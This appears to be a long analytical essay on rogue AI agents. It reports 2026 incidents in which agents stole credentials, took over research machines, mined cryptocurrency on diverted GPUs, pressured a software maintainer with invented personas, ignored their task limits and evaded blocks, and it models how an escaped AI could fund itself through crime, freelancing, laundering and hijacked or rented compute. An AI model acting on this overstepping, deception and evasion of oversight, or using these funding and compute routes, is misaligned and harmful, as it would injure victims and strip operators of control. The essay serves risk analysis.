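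Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not mentioned running out of budget. Activity fell sharply and did not recover, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer at Hugging Face. The remaining agents could only wait for OpenAI to launch new ones, unlike the survivors of a raid in the growth models.

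### What later agents inherited

Some of the gains outlasted the agents that made them. The agent that started the message board had little budget left when it met a second agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second went on to direct hundreds of others.

OpenAI had also shut down an earlier message board on 5 July and moved to a clean installation, but agents built a new board within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents had an earlier board and unauthorised internet access. The model may therefore have learned to look for such channels, and if so, wiping the board did not remove that habit from its weights.

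On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to regain administrator access, then used that access to take control of a large group of OpenAI's research machines.

The growth equation counts only running units, so it omits what stopped units leave for later ones. Stopping a unit does not cancel the passwords it stole or delete the notes it left, and both can raise the next group's chance of success, p. Removing the agents therefore has to include cancelling those passwords and deleting those notes. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

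### Processing power, accounts and data elsewhere

An experimental agent called ROME came closest to earning money. Its developers, a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, found that it had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that they first took this for an ordinary security breach. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* reports that the behaviour returned in several training runs in late 2025. In their paper, quoted in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers stressed that the agent had not been prompted to do this.

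ROME has 30 billion weights, about as many as the model that made a chain of three copies in the Palisade tests, so its size alone would not have kept it from running elsewhere. But it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware at their expense, while an agent running elsewhere would have to earn more from mining than it paid for processors.

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in July in which agents from seven models tried to solve a security exercise with open internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Accepting the code might have given the agent access to the computers of everyone who installed the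 software.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

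In other cases, agents gained only access or information. Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists Claude models that entered three organisations' systems between April and July, and a Gemini model that entered three companies' systems in May. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic's agents exploited a flaw in a state website to obtain data without paying. Avoiding the fee was a very small financial gain.

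In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of press reports, reports 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and found the real server again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

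In the autumn, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### What stopped them

| Case | Duration | Who noticed | What stopped or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July at Hugging Face; until 20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July | Most agents stopped on 12 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest, and OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July |
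| ROME | Several training runs | Internal security alarms | The researchers tightened its restrictions |
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring; the maintainer who refused the code | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Epoch AI's website | At least three hours on 20 October | Epoch AI | Blocks on access, which some agents tried to get around |
| Email scripts | Not applicable | OpenAI | The agent never ran them |

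The targets could protect themselves but could not stop the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents they were. Cancelling stolen passwords protected Hugging Face, much as patching its software protected Birch, the freight company. The testing at OpenAI continued for another week, during which agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

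Only the operators could end the agents' activity, and OpenAI had several chances to do so earlier. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they decided it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes other missed signs. OpenAI has since built monitoring that it says would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

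OpenAI stopped the tests within hours of understanding what had happened. Finding every running version of the research model's family took longer. OpenAI reported them all shut down by 23 July, then found another with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. These versions ran on OpenAI's own computers, where it had full legal authority and its own records. Copies on strangers' machines would presumably take much longer to find.

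The agents' own decisions did the least to end the incidents. Some agents that Hugging Face locked out waited, or told the others on the board that a password no longer worked. One coordinator seems to have given up on the access when it proved useless for its exercise. An agent whose task was to earn money would have less reason to give up.

### Early expansion or careless testing

Some researchers see the incidents as early signs that AI systems will expand on their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its compute. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of this kind could take over the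 internet with a persistent botnet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) dates his forecast to September.

Several security and computing experts see ordinary carelessness in the incidents. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that the sandboxes (closed test environments) were extremely lax and that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks a takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because very few computers can run the most capable models.

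Much of the evidence supports the sceptics' account of the causes. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its staff let the tests continue after clear warnings. But Misra's claim that agents did exactly what their training taught them is too strong. OpenAI's instructions allowed only one way to solve each exercise, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined it anyway. Negligence at OpenAI also doesn't explain how quickly the agents moved through the systems of Hugging Face, which was not running the test.

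The sceptics' explanation matters to the growth argument mainly because it affects how many AIs escape. If lax testing causes most escapes, better test environments would reduce the number of new escapes per generation, F in the earlier formula for the steady population. Thickstun's objection is about the ceiling. In the laboratory tests, small open-weight models copied themselves to ordinary rented machines, which answers the objection for models of that size but not for models as large as those involved in the Hugging Face attack.

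### The cases nobody has found

Most of these agents were caught because they overloaded an internal service, sent data through an anonymity network or produced traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. An agent that rented a server and paid its bills on time would set off none of these alarms. The record includes only agents that were detected, so it cannot rule out that others have kept their gains. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind the models' capabilities.

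Public reports also lag behind the incidents. The company Manifold Security has collected 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, and the median time from first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). At that pace, about half of the incidents that began in late October 2026 would still be undisclosed at the end of the year. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. In one case, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki before OpenAI had disclosed it, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026).

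The known cases also make removal look easier than it would be after a full escape. Nearly all the agents ran on computers that their developer or tester controlled, so the loss rate, μ, could jump to 100% as soon as somebody decided to act.

The record may also exaggerate the danger because testers often switch off filters and set tasks that agents cannot complete honestly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests. People can also blame AI for events it did not cause. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

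## Money: how fast an agent's income could grow

As far as public reports show, none of the agents in the incidents of 2026 paid for the computers it ran on. An agent that could pay for its computers would no longer need its developer's machines or anyone else's. It would spend its income on compute to run more copies of itself, and those copies would earn more income.

### How fast the loop turns

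Suppose a rogue AI owns N chips, each chip costs C dollars, and the copies running on it earn m dollars a day after electricity, hosting and all other running costs. If the AI spends everything on new chips, it buys N × m/C of them per day. The fleet grows by the same fraction, m/C, every day, so

doubling time = 0.69 × C/m

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. Assume, purely for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000. If it nets $50 a day, the fleet doubles in about 416 days. If it nets $500, the fleet doubles in about 42.

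The ratio C/m is the time a chip takes to pay for itself, which is 600 days in the slow case and 60 in the fast one. The fleet grows only if the average chip lasts longer than that before it breaks or somebody seizes it. If the AI lost 5% of its chips a month, the slow fleet would stop growing, while the fast one would double in 46 days instead of 42. To stop the fast fleet from growing, defenders would have to seize about 1.7% of its chips every day.

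An AI that rents chips needs much less capital than one that buys them. If each dollar of rent brings back R dollars after T days, the doubling time is 0.69 × T/ln R days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a chip costs $48 a day. If copies earn $60 a day per chip and get paid two weeks later, their number would double about every six weeks, although they clear only $12 a day per chip. An owner clearing $12 a day on each $30,000 chip would need almost five years to double its chips. But renting is more fragile, because a 20% fall in pay would cut income to $48 a day, which only covers the rent, and end the growth.

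The rental price also shows how unusual the fast case for bought chips is. Someone who owns a chip and rents it out at $2 an hour takes in at most $48 a day, so $50 a day is close to an ordinary return. To net $500 a day, an AI's copies have to earn more than ten times the rent of the chip they run on. That gives anyone else who can rent the same chip and run an equally good model a reason to compete, which pushes the income down. A rogue AI could keep a large margin only where others can't compete or don't want to.

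### Income from crime

Crime is the obvious candidate for a rogue agent's source of income, because developers train commercial models to refuse it. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025. According to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, that was 8% less than the year before, even though the number of claimed attacks rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%.

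TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* puts the share of ransoms paid at 28%, the lowest so far, and reports that Chainalysis partly credits better incident response. If that is right, absorption hurts the attacker more than the growth equation allows, because a company like Alder reduces the attacker's income by not paying. Absorption doesn't reduce income from theft or fraud, where the criminal already has the money when the victim starts to recover. It also doesn't help much when the criminal threatens to publish stolen data.

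It is not entirely certain that ransomware income has fallen. Chainalysis has already revised its 2024 figure, to $892 million, and may revise the 2025 one. Gangs may also exaggerate the attacks they claim. Bashir (2026) reports that the median payment rose by 368% in 2025, so an AI that could predict which victims would pay would earn much more than the average suggests.

Fraud brings in more money than ransomware. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses at $3 billion from business email compromise and $8.6 billion from investment fraud. SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Neared $21 Billion in 2025* gives $20.9 billion for all crimes reported to IC3, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses involving cryptocurrency, which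 overlap with these categories, rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

These numbers understate the harm because, as CyberScoop notes, they include only incidents that victims reported to the FBI. They may overstate what criminals have left to spend, because banks recover some of the money and helpers take a cut. Much of the criminals' work is writing convincing messages, which language models do well. Agents can already run phishing campaigns that fool people about as often as human experts do, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

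*North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) also reports, from Chainalysis data, that thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 59% of it for North Korea. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, brought in $1.5 billion. Income that arrives in such lumps doesn't follow the doubling formula. If an AI could spend $1.5 billion freely, it could buy 50,000 chips at $30,000 each. A fleet that started with one chip would need almost 16 doublings to reach that size. State hackers with years of experience carried out the Bybit theft, and there is no evidence that an autonomous agent could do the same. But because one might, a slow doubling time in an AI's first months would be weak reassurance.

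### What current agents can earn from legal work

Paid remote work is a far larger market than crime if it includes salaried jobs. Agents have quickly improved at it on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. The work includes logos, sound effects, reports, data analysis and architectural drawings. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects were worth $143,991 in total, with an average of about $600 and a median of $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

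In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, and by 10 November Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The second-best model, Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it cannot exceed 100%, so growth must slow soon.

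Some of the gain came from more generous conditions. The original test allowed $30 of model use per project. The July set-up, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent, which criticised the first one's work until the second agent accepted it or the budget ran out.

The scores and budgets give a rough idea of whether such work would be profitable. The table multiplies the success rate by the fee and compares the result with $150, the cost cap per attempt. The real cost was often lower, and the cap for Fable 5.2 may be different.

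| Model | Success rate | Expected fee, average project ($600) | Expected fee, median project ($200) | Gain or loss per attempt at $150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 (July) | 15.8% | $95 | $32 | −$55 on the average, −$118 on the median |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 41.3% | $248 | $83 | +$98 on the average, −$67 on the median |

On these assumptions, freelancing went from unprofitable to profitable in four months, but only for an agent that gets the larger projects. The calculation also assumes that the agent succeeds as often on large projects as on small ones. The Center for AI Safety's data support this, since success rates did not fall on projects that had taken the freelancers longer.

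An escaped model would pay for chips instead of paying the developer's price. If it had Fable 5.2's success rate and attempted one average project per chip per day, each chip would bring in $248 a day before running costs, and a fleet of $30,000 chips would double in about 84 days. Large models often need several chips, and if each copy needed eight, the doubling time would be closer to two years. But one set of chips can also work on several projects at once, which would shorten that time.

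The test leaves out the parts of freelancing that would probably be hardest for a rogue AI. Agents don't have to find clients, negotiate with them or answer their questions, and no project lasts for months. An agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and that an automated judge accepted GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator because its 3D model was unusable. A freelancer who did this regularly would soon run out of clients, although a rogue AI could open another account under a new name.

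Models have done less well in tests on other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

An agent that ran its own business would not need to satisfy an employer. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan.

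This shows that a current model can design a plausible business almost alone, but Mollick wrote his account around the model's launch, before there could be a year of sales to judge the business by. Even $20,000 a year is only $55 a day. If each business occupied one $30,000 chip, the fleet would double in a little over a year. It would grow much faster if each chip could run ten such businesses and each business could find its own customers.

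### Getting paid and laundering the money

A rogue AI has little use for money in an account that somebody can freeze. Banks must verify the identity of a legal person before they open an account, and an AI system is not a legal person. In AISI's tests of April 2025, every model failed to pass an identity check with a fake identity, but AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators had already improved. Cryptocurrency is easier for an agent to use because a wallet needs no identity check, though the agent may still face checks when it exchanges the money for dollars or rents from a large cloud provider.

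People can pass the checks on the agent's behalf. North Korean workers used AI tools to get remote jobs at more than 320 companies, but they relied on accomplices in the United States to keep the employers' laptops running there. Criminals often use money mules for thefts of up to about $50,000 per victim. The mules pass the money on through their own accounts, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Larger sums usually require shell companies. Any accomplice could steal the money or talk to the police.

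Criminals can also buy laundering as a service. Chainalysis counted more than $82 billion of illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets. After the Bybit theft, the hackers laundered $160 million within 48 hours. That was about 11% of what they took, and it would rent more than 9,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. Account checks therefore seem more likely to slow a skilled criminal than to stop one.

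Even a modest laundering fee greatly slows growth when margins are thin. Suppose a $30,000 chip brings in $100 a day and costs $50 a day to run. A 20% fee on the income cuts the net income from $50 a day to $30, so an agent that reinvests all of it would take 693 days to double its chips instead of 416. A 50% fee would leave nothing to reinvest. Freezing half of the agent's payments would have the same effect, and this form of removal doesn't require anyone to find a running copy.

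### The ceiling set by the market

A rogue AI can't keep running more chips than its income pays for. Renting a chip around the clock at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, so an income of $1 billion a year keeps about 57,000 chips running. Prices vary with chip type and contract length, and at $4 an hour the same income would support half as many. The table applies both prices, which are assumptions, to the markets above.

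| Market in 2025 | Size | Chips at $2 an hour | Chips at $4 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ransomware payments | $820 million | 47,000 | 23,000 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 174,000 | 87,000 |
| Cryptocurrency theft | $3.4 billion | 194,000 | 97,000 |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 1.2 million | 600,000 |

Each number is calculated for an AI that takes over the whole market, launders the money at no cost and spends it only on compute. An AI that took a tenth of all ransomware payments could rent about 4,700 chips at the lower price. There would be fewer units than chips for a model like GLM-5.2, which needs many chips per copy, but there could be more units than chips for a small model.

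At the speeds in the first example, an agent would take a long time to reach these ceilings. Growing from one chip to 57,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 18 years for a fleet that nets $50 a day per chip. A fleet that nets $500 would take less than two years, and by then its victims' losses would be impossible to overlook.

The ceiling can also rise. At the 2025 growth rate, losses reported to the FBI would take three years to double, while the fleet doubles in weeks. A fall in the price of compute raises the ceiling faster, because halving the price doubles the number of chips the same income supports. The table also covers only crimes that people already commit. An AI that worked for almost nothing could defraud victims who are not worth a human criminal's time, or do small jobs that nobody would pay a person to do.

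### Why early growth says little about later growth

Income per copy falls long before the AI's total income reaches a ceiling. The first copies take the easiest victims and the best-paid jobs, and later copies get what remains or have to undercut the earlier ones. Copies of one model are especially likely to compete with each other, since they have the same skills and tend to look for the same opportunities.

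To see the effect on growth, suppose that net income per chip starts at $500 a day and falls linearly to zero at 10,000 chips. The last column applies the formula to the income at each point.

| Chips | Net income per chip per day | Doubling time at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $495 | 42 days |
| 1,000 | $450 | 46 days |
| 5,000 | $250 | 83 days |
| 9,000 | $50 | 416 days |
| 10,000 | $0 | No growth |

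The fleet's growth would hardly slow between 100 and 1,000 chips. Someone extrapolating the 42-day doubling time from there would predict 100,000 chips about nine months later, ten times as many as the market can support.

The freelance market already shows this crowding, although the AI copies there belong to lawful users. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell 13%, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork also told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Many clients now do such jobs themselves with a chatbot. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole platform.

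Reputation counts for less on Upwork than it used to, which would help an agent without a work history. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, ratings and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better predictor. An unknown agent could therefore win work by charging less, but other people's agents could do the same, and competing mainly on price would leave little profit to reinvest.

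Other data suggest that pay holds up where AI can't finish the job alone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers reported more work than a year earlier and 15% reported less. Clients had asked 36.6% of the freelancers to fix or finish work that AI had produced, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply. So the better-paid work is partly work that agents got wrong, and a rogue agent of the same ability would get it wrong too.

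A rogue AI running on a publicly available model also has to compete with lawful copies of better models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than their predecessors cost. A client who can buy the model directly has little reason to pay an anonymous freelancer much more than that. Dean Ball expects the price of online piecework to fall close to running costs. That seems right for this kind of work, and it would reduce a rogue AI's income as much as any human freelancer's.

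An AI whose income had levelled off because of crowding could still have a second period of fast growth, like the one that Mirai's attack on routers started. This could happen if the AI learned to pass identity checks, took up a new kind of fraud or obtained a better model. Its income would then rise in steps, and observers could mistake each plateau for the limit.

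## Compute: what could be rented, bought or hijacked, and the ceilings

The ceilings in the previous section assumed that a rogue AI could rent as many chips as it could pay for. Whether it could do so depends on how many chips exist, who controls them and who the owners will deal with.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Researchers count AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and a chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this measure is an imperfect guide to real performance.

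Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were running, because new chips take months to install. By 31 March 2026, 20.2 million were running, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch analysis. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, about 40 million would have been running by the end of October.

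Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Applied to the March total, the remaining 29% comes to about 5.9 million H100-equivalents.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. The middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading AI developers in December 2025. Two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly everything they use. A rogue AI that rented chips would therefore be doing what they do, though it would be a tiny customer next to OpenAI, which uses an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

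### What one copy needs

A model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in the chips' memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte each usually lowers quality somewhat, but it shrinks GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model in Anthropic's tests, from over a terabyte to about 372 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the compressed model. Qwen3.6-27B, which made the chain of three copies in the Palisade tests, needs about 14 gigabytes after the same compression.

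To write each token, the chips must read every weight the model uses for it, so memory speed divided by the amount read caps how fast one agent can work. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* applies this to GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, which reads about 21 gigabytes per token. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips reads 64 terabytes a second, so it could write at most 3,047 tokens a second for one user. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, according to *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, so eight of them could write at most about 1,280. Real speeds are lower because the chips also have to compute and exchange data.

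Some small models use only a small share of their weights for each token. Gemma 4 26B uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion, and point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running it on an old server processor. If models like this learn to copy themselves reliably, a rogue AI could also use ordinary servers that have no graphics processor.

The table applies the same calculation to three models. It assumes that GLM-5.2 reads as much per token as GLM-5, and that an H100 rents for $3.99 per hour, a list price from October 2026.

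| Model, compressed | Hardware | Memory for the weights | Speed limit (tokens per second) | Rent per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight H100s | 372 GB | 1,280 | $32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One H100 | 14 GB | 250 | $4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer | 13 GB | 140 | Not rented |

A copy of GLM-5.2 would have to earn about $770 a day to pay for its server. It could work several jobs at once, because agents on the same server share one set of weights and each needs only its own working memory. Each copy counted below is one loaded set of weights, so there could be many times more agents than copies, each working more slowly.

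### Renting against paying customers

A rent of $2 an hour, the lower of the two assumed earlier, is now near the bottom of the market. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts most on-demand prices for a single H100 between $2 and $7. IntuitionLabs reports that between August and October, Runpod's price rose from $3.29 to $3.99 and Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of time from $5.19 to $5.97. In the earlier example, copies earned $60 a day per chip and paid $48 in rent. At $3.99 an hour, the rent is $96 a day, so that population would lose money and shrink.

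Lawful customers drove these increases. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% and that there was a run on chips at cloud companies. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had risen 48% in 60 days, and cited a Bank of America forecast that demand will exceed supply through 2029. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely causes of the shortage. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and all the ransoms Chainalysis counted in 2025 would cover 1.6% of that.

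A rogue AI that became a large customer would also push up its own costs. Suppose it rents 50,000 chips at $4 an hour each and wants 10,000 more, and the extra demand raises the price for all its chips by 10%. Its bill goes from $200,000 an hour to $264,000, so each additional chip adds $6.40 an hour. These rising costs would stop its growth well before the market ran out of chips. A long contract would protect it from such increases, but only a customer that can pass for an established business is likely to get one.

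### Identity checks

Large cloud companies verify new customers, limit how much a new account can rent and look for suspicious use. For a long reservation, they usually also require a registered business, a credit check and a check against export rules. A rogue AI could try to get around these checks in the same ways it would a bank's.

The effect of the checks depends on how many accounts the AI can keep open:

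chips held = accounts opened per day × days an account lasts × chips per account

If the AI opens ten accounts a day, and each lasts 30 days and rents eight chips, it can hold 2,400 chips at a time, enough for 300 copies of GLM-5.2. If stricter identity checks halve the number of new accounts and better fraud detection halves how long they last, it can hold only 600 chips. Closing accounts is a form of removal, so identity checks and removal reinforce each other here.

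A limit of four H100s per new account would hinder large models even more, because four H100s have only 320 gigabytes of memory and compressed GLM-5.2 needs 372. The limit would have to be lower for newer chips, which have more memory.

Other providers check their customers less. Some marketplaces accept cryptocurrency, and one that invites AI agents to buy compute has advertised hundreds of H100s, enough to hold a few dozen copies of GLM-5.2. Akash, the marketplace that published Narahari's article, lists an H100 at $2.73 an hour, compared with $6.88 for Amazon's on-demand service. A rogue AI could therefore avoid the large companies without paying more per chip, but it would get far fewer chips. That number could rise as the marketplaces grow, and the chips outside the five largest owners could in principle hold 730,000 copies of GLM-5.2. Checks at those five would not be enough if the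 rest of the market had none.

### Stolen accounts, graphics cards and gaming PCs

Criminals use stolen accounts, which have already passed the identity check, to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models at the owners' expense. At Amazon's on-demand price, a server with eight H100s costs the owner about $1,300 a day. A small firm would notice that on its next bill, but a company that spends millions on compute might not. If thieves held one in a thousand of the world's AI chips at any given time, they would have about 20,000, enough to run 2,500 copies of GLM-5.2.

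Gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B. At an assumed $3,000 each, $30 million would buy 10,000 of them. Shops rarely check who buys a graphics card, but people would have to house and install the cards. If each drew half a kilowatt, all 10,000 would need five megawatts, so the AI would probably have to spread them over many buildings and pay many helpers.

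Hijacking gaming PCs would avoid these costs. A botnet of two million home computers, about the size of Kimwolf, would include 40,000 suitable graphics cards if one computer in 50 had one. If a third of those 40,000 computers were on at any moment, about 13,000 copies could run. The owners might notice, since running a model on the card slows games and makes the fans loud. Both shares are assumptions, but they suggest that a few tens of thousands of gaming PCs would be worth more to a rogue AI than millions of smaller devices.

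### What a million TV boxes are worth

In Anthropic's test, 15 cheap TV boxes together ran one copy of Gemma 4 26B at 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a million boxes would run about 66,700 copies and generate 26,000 tokens a second in total.

An agent on rented hardware might work at 30 tokens a second, so a million TV boxes producing 26,000 tokens a second in total would match the output of about 870 such agents. The boxes would also take longer to finish each job. A job that needs 100,000 tokens would take one rented agent just under an hour, but a group of boxes would need three days.

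Anthropic's own comparison gives an even lower value, equating about two million boxes with roughly 40 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. A million boxes would then match 20 H100s, which rent for about $80 an hour in total, or $1,900 a day. A rogue AI with that much money would hardly need the boxes for their computing power.

Tom's Hardware calls the comparison messy and notes that the boxes in the test had four gigabytes of memory, a lot for such cheap devices. A real botnet would also include better hardware, and most of its devices wouldn't have to run a model. One clear advantage of the boxes is that no hosting provider can shut the AI out of all of them. A few hundred agents that survive every raid on rented servers could start the growth again.

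### Physical limits

Network delays are a bigger obstacle for scattered machines than for a data centre. When several machines share a model, each token has to pass through all of them in turn. If each hop over home internet connections takes 50 milliseconds, 15 hops take 0.75 seconds, so an agent running across 15 machines can't write more than about 1.3 tokens a second, however fast the processors are. An agent using GLM-5.2 spread over 20 gaming PCs would write at most one token a second. The machines could work on other tasks while the data travels, so the delay limits each agent's speed more than the group's total output.

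Chip production limits the world's stock of AI chips but would hardly limit a single buyer. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, going by the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At $2 an hour, $1 billion a year would rent 57,000 chips, about 1.3% of that quarter's shipments. The shortage would affect a rogue AI through higher prices and longer waits. SemiAnalysis reports that demand for AI chips has also raised the price of ordinary computer memory, which makes it more expensive to build machines from retail parts.

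Electricity matters most to an AI that owns its chips, because an AI that rents them leaves the power supply to the provider. A worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes 1,500 watts per installed H100. At that rate, one copy of GLM-5.2 on eight chips would draw 12 kilowatts, as much as nine or ten average American homes, and a thousand copies would draw 12 megawatts. Power is a serious constraint for the industry as a whole. The world's AI chips already needed over 10 gigawatts in January, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Whole sites draw roughly twice as much as their chips because of cooling and other overheads.

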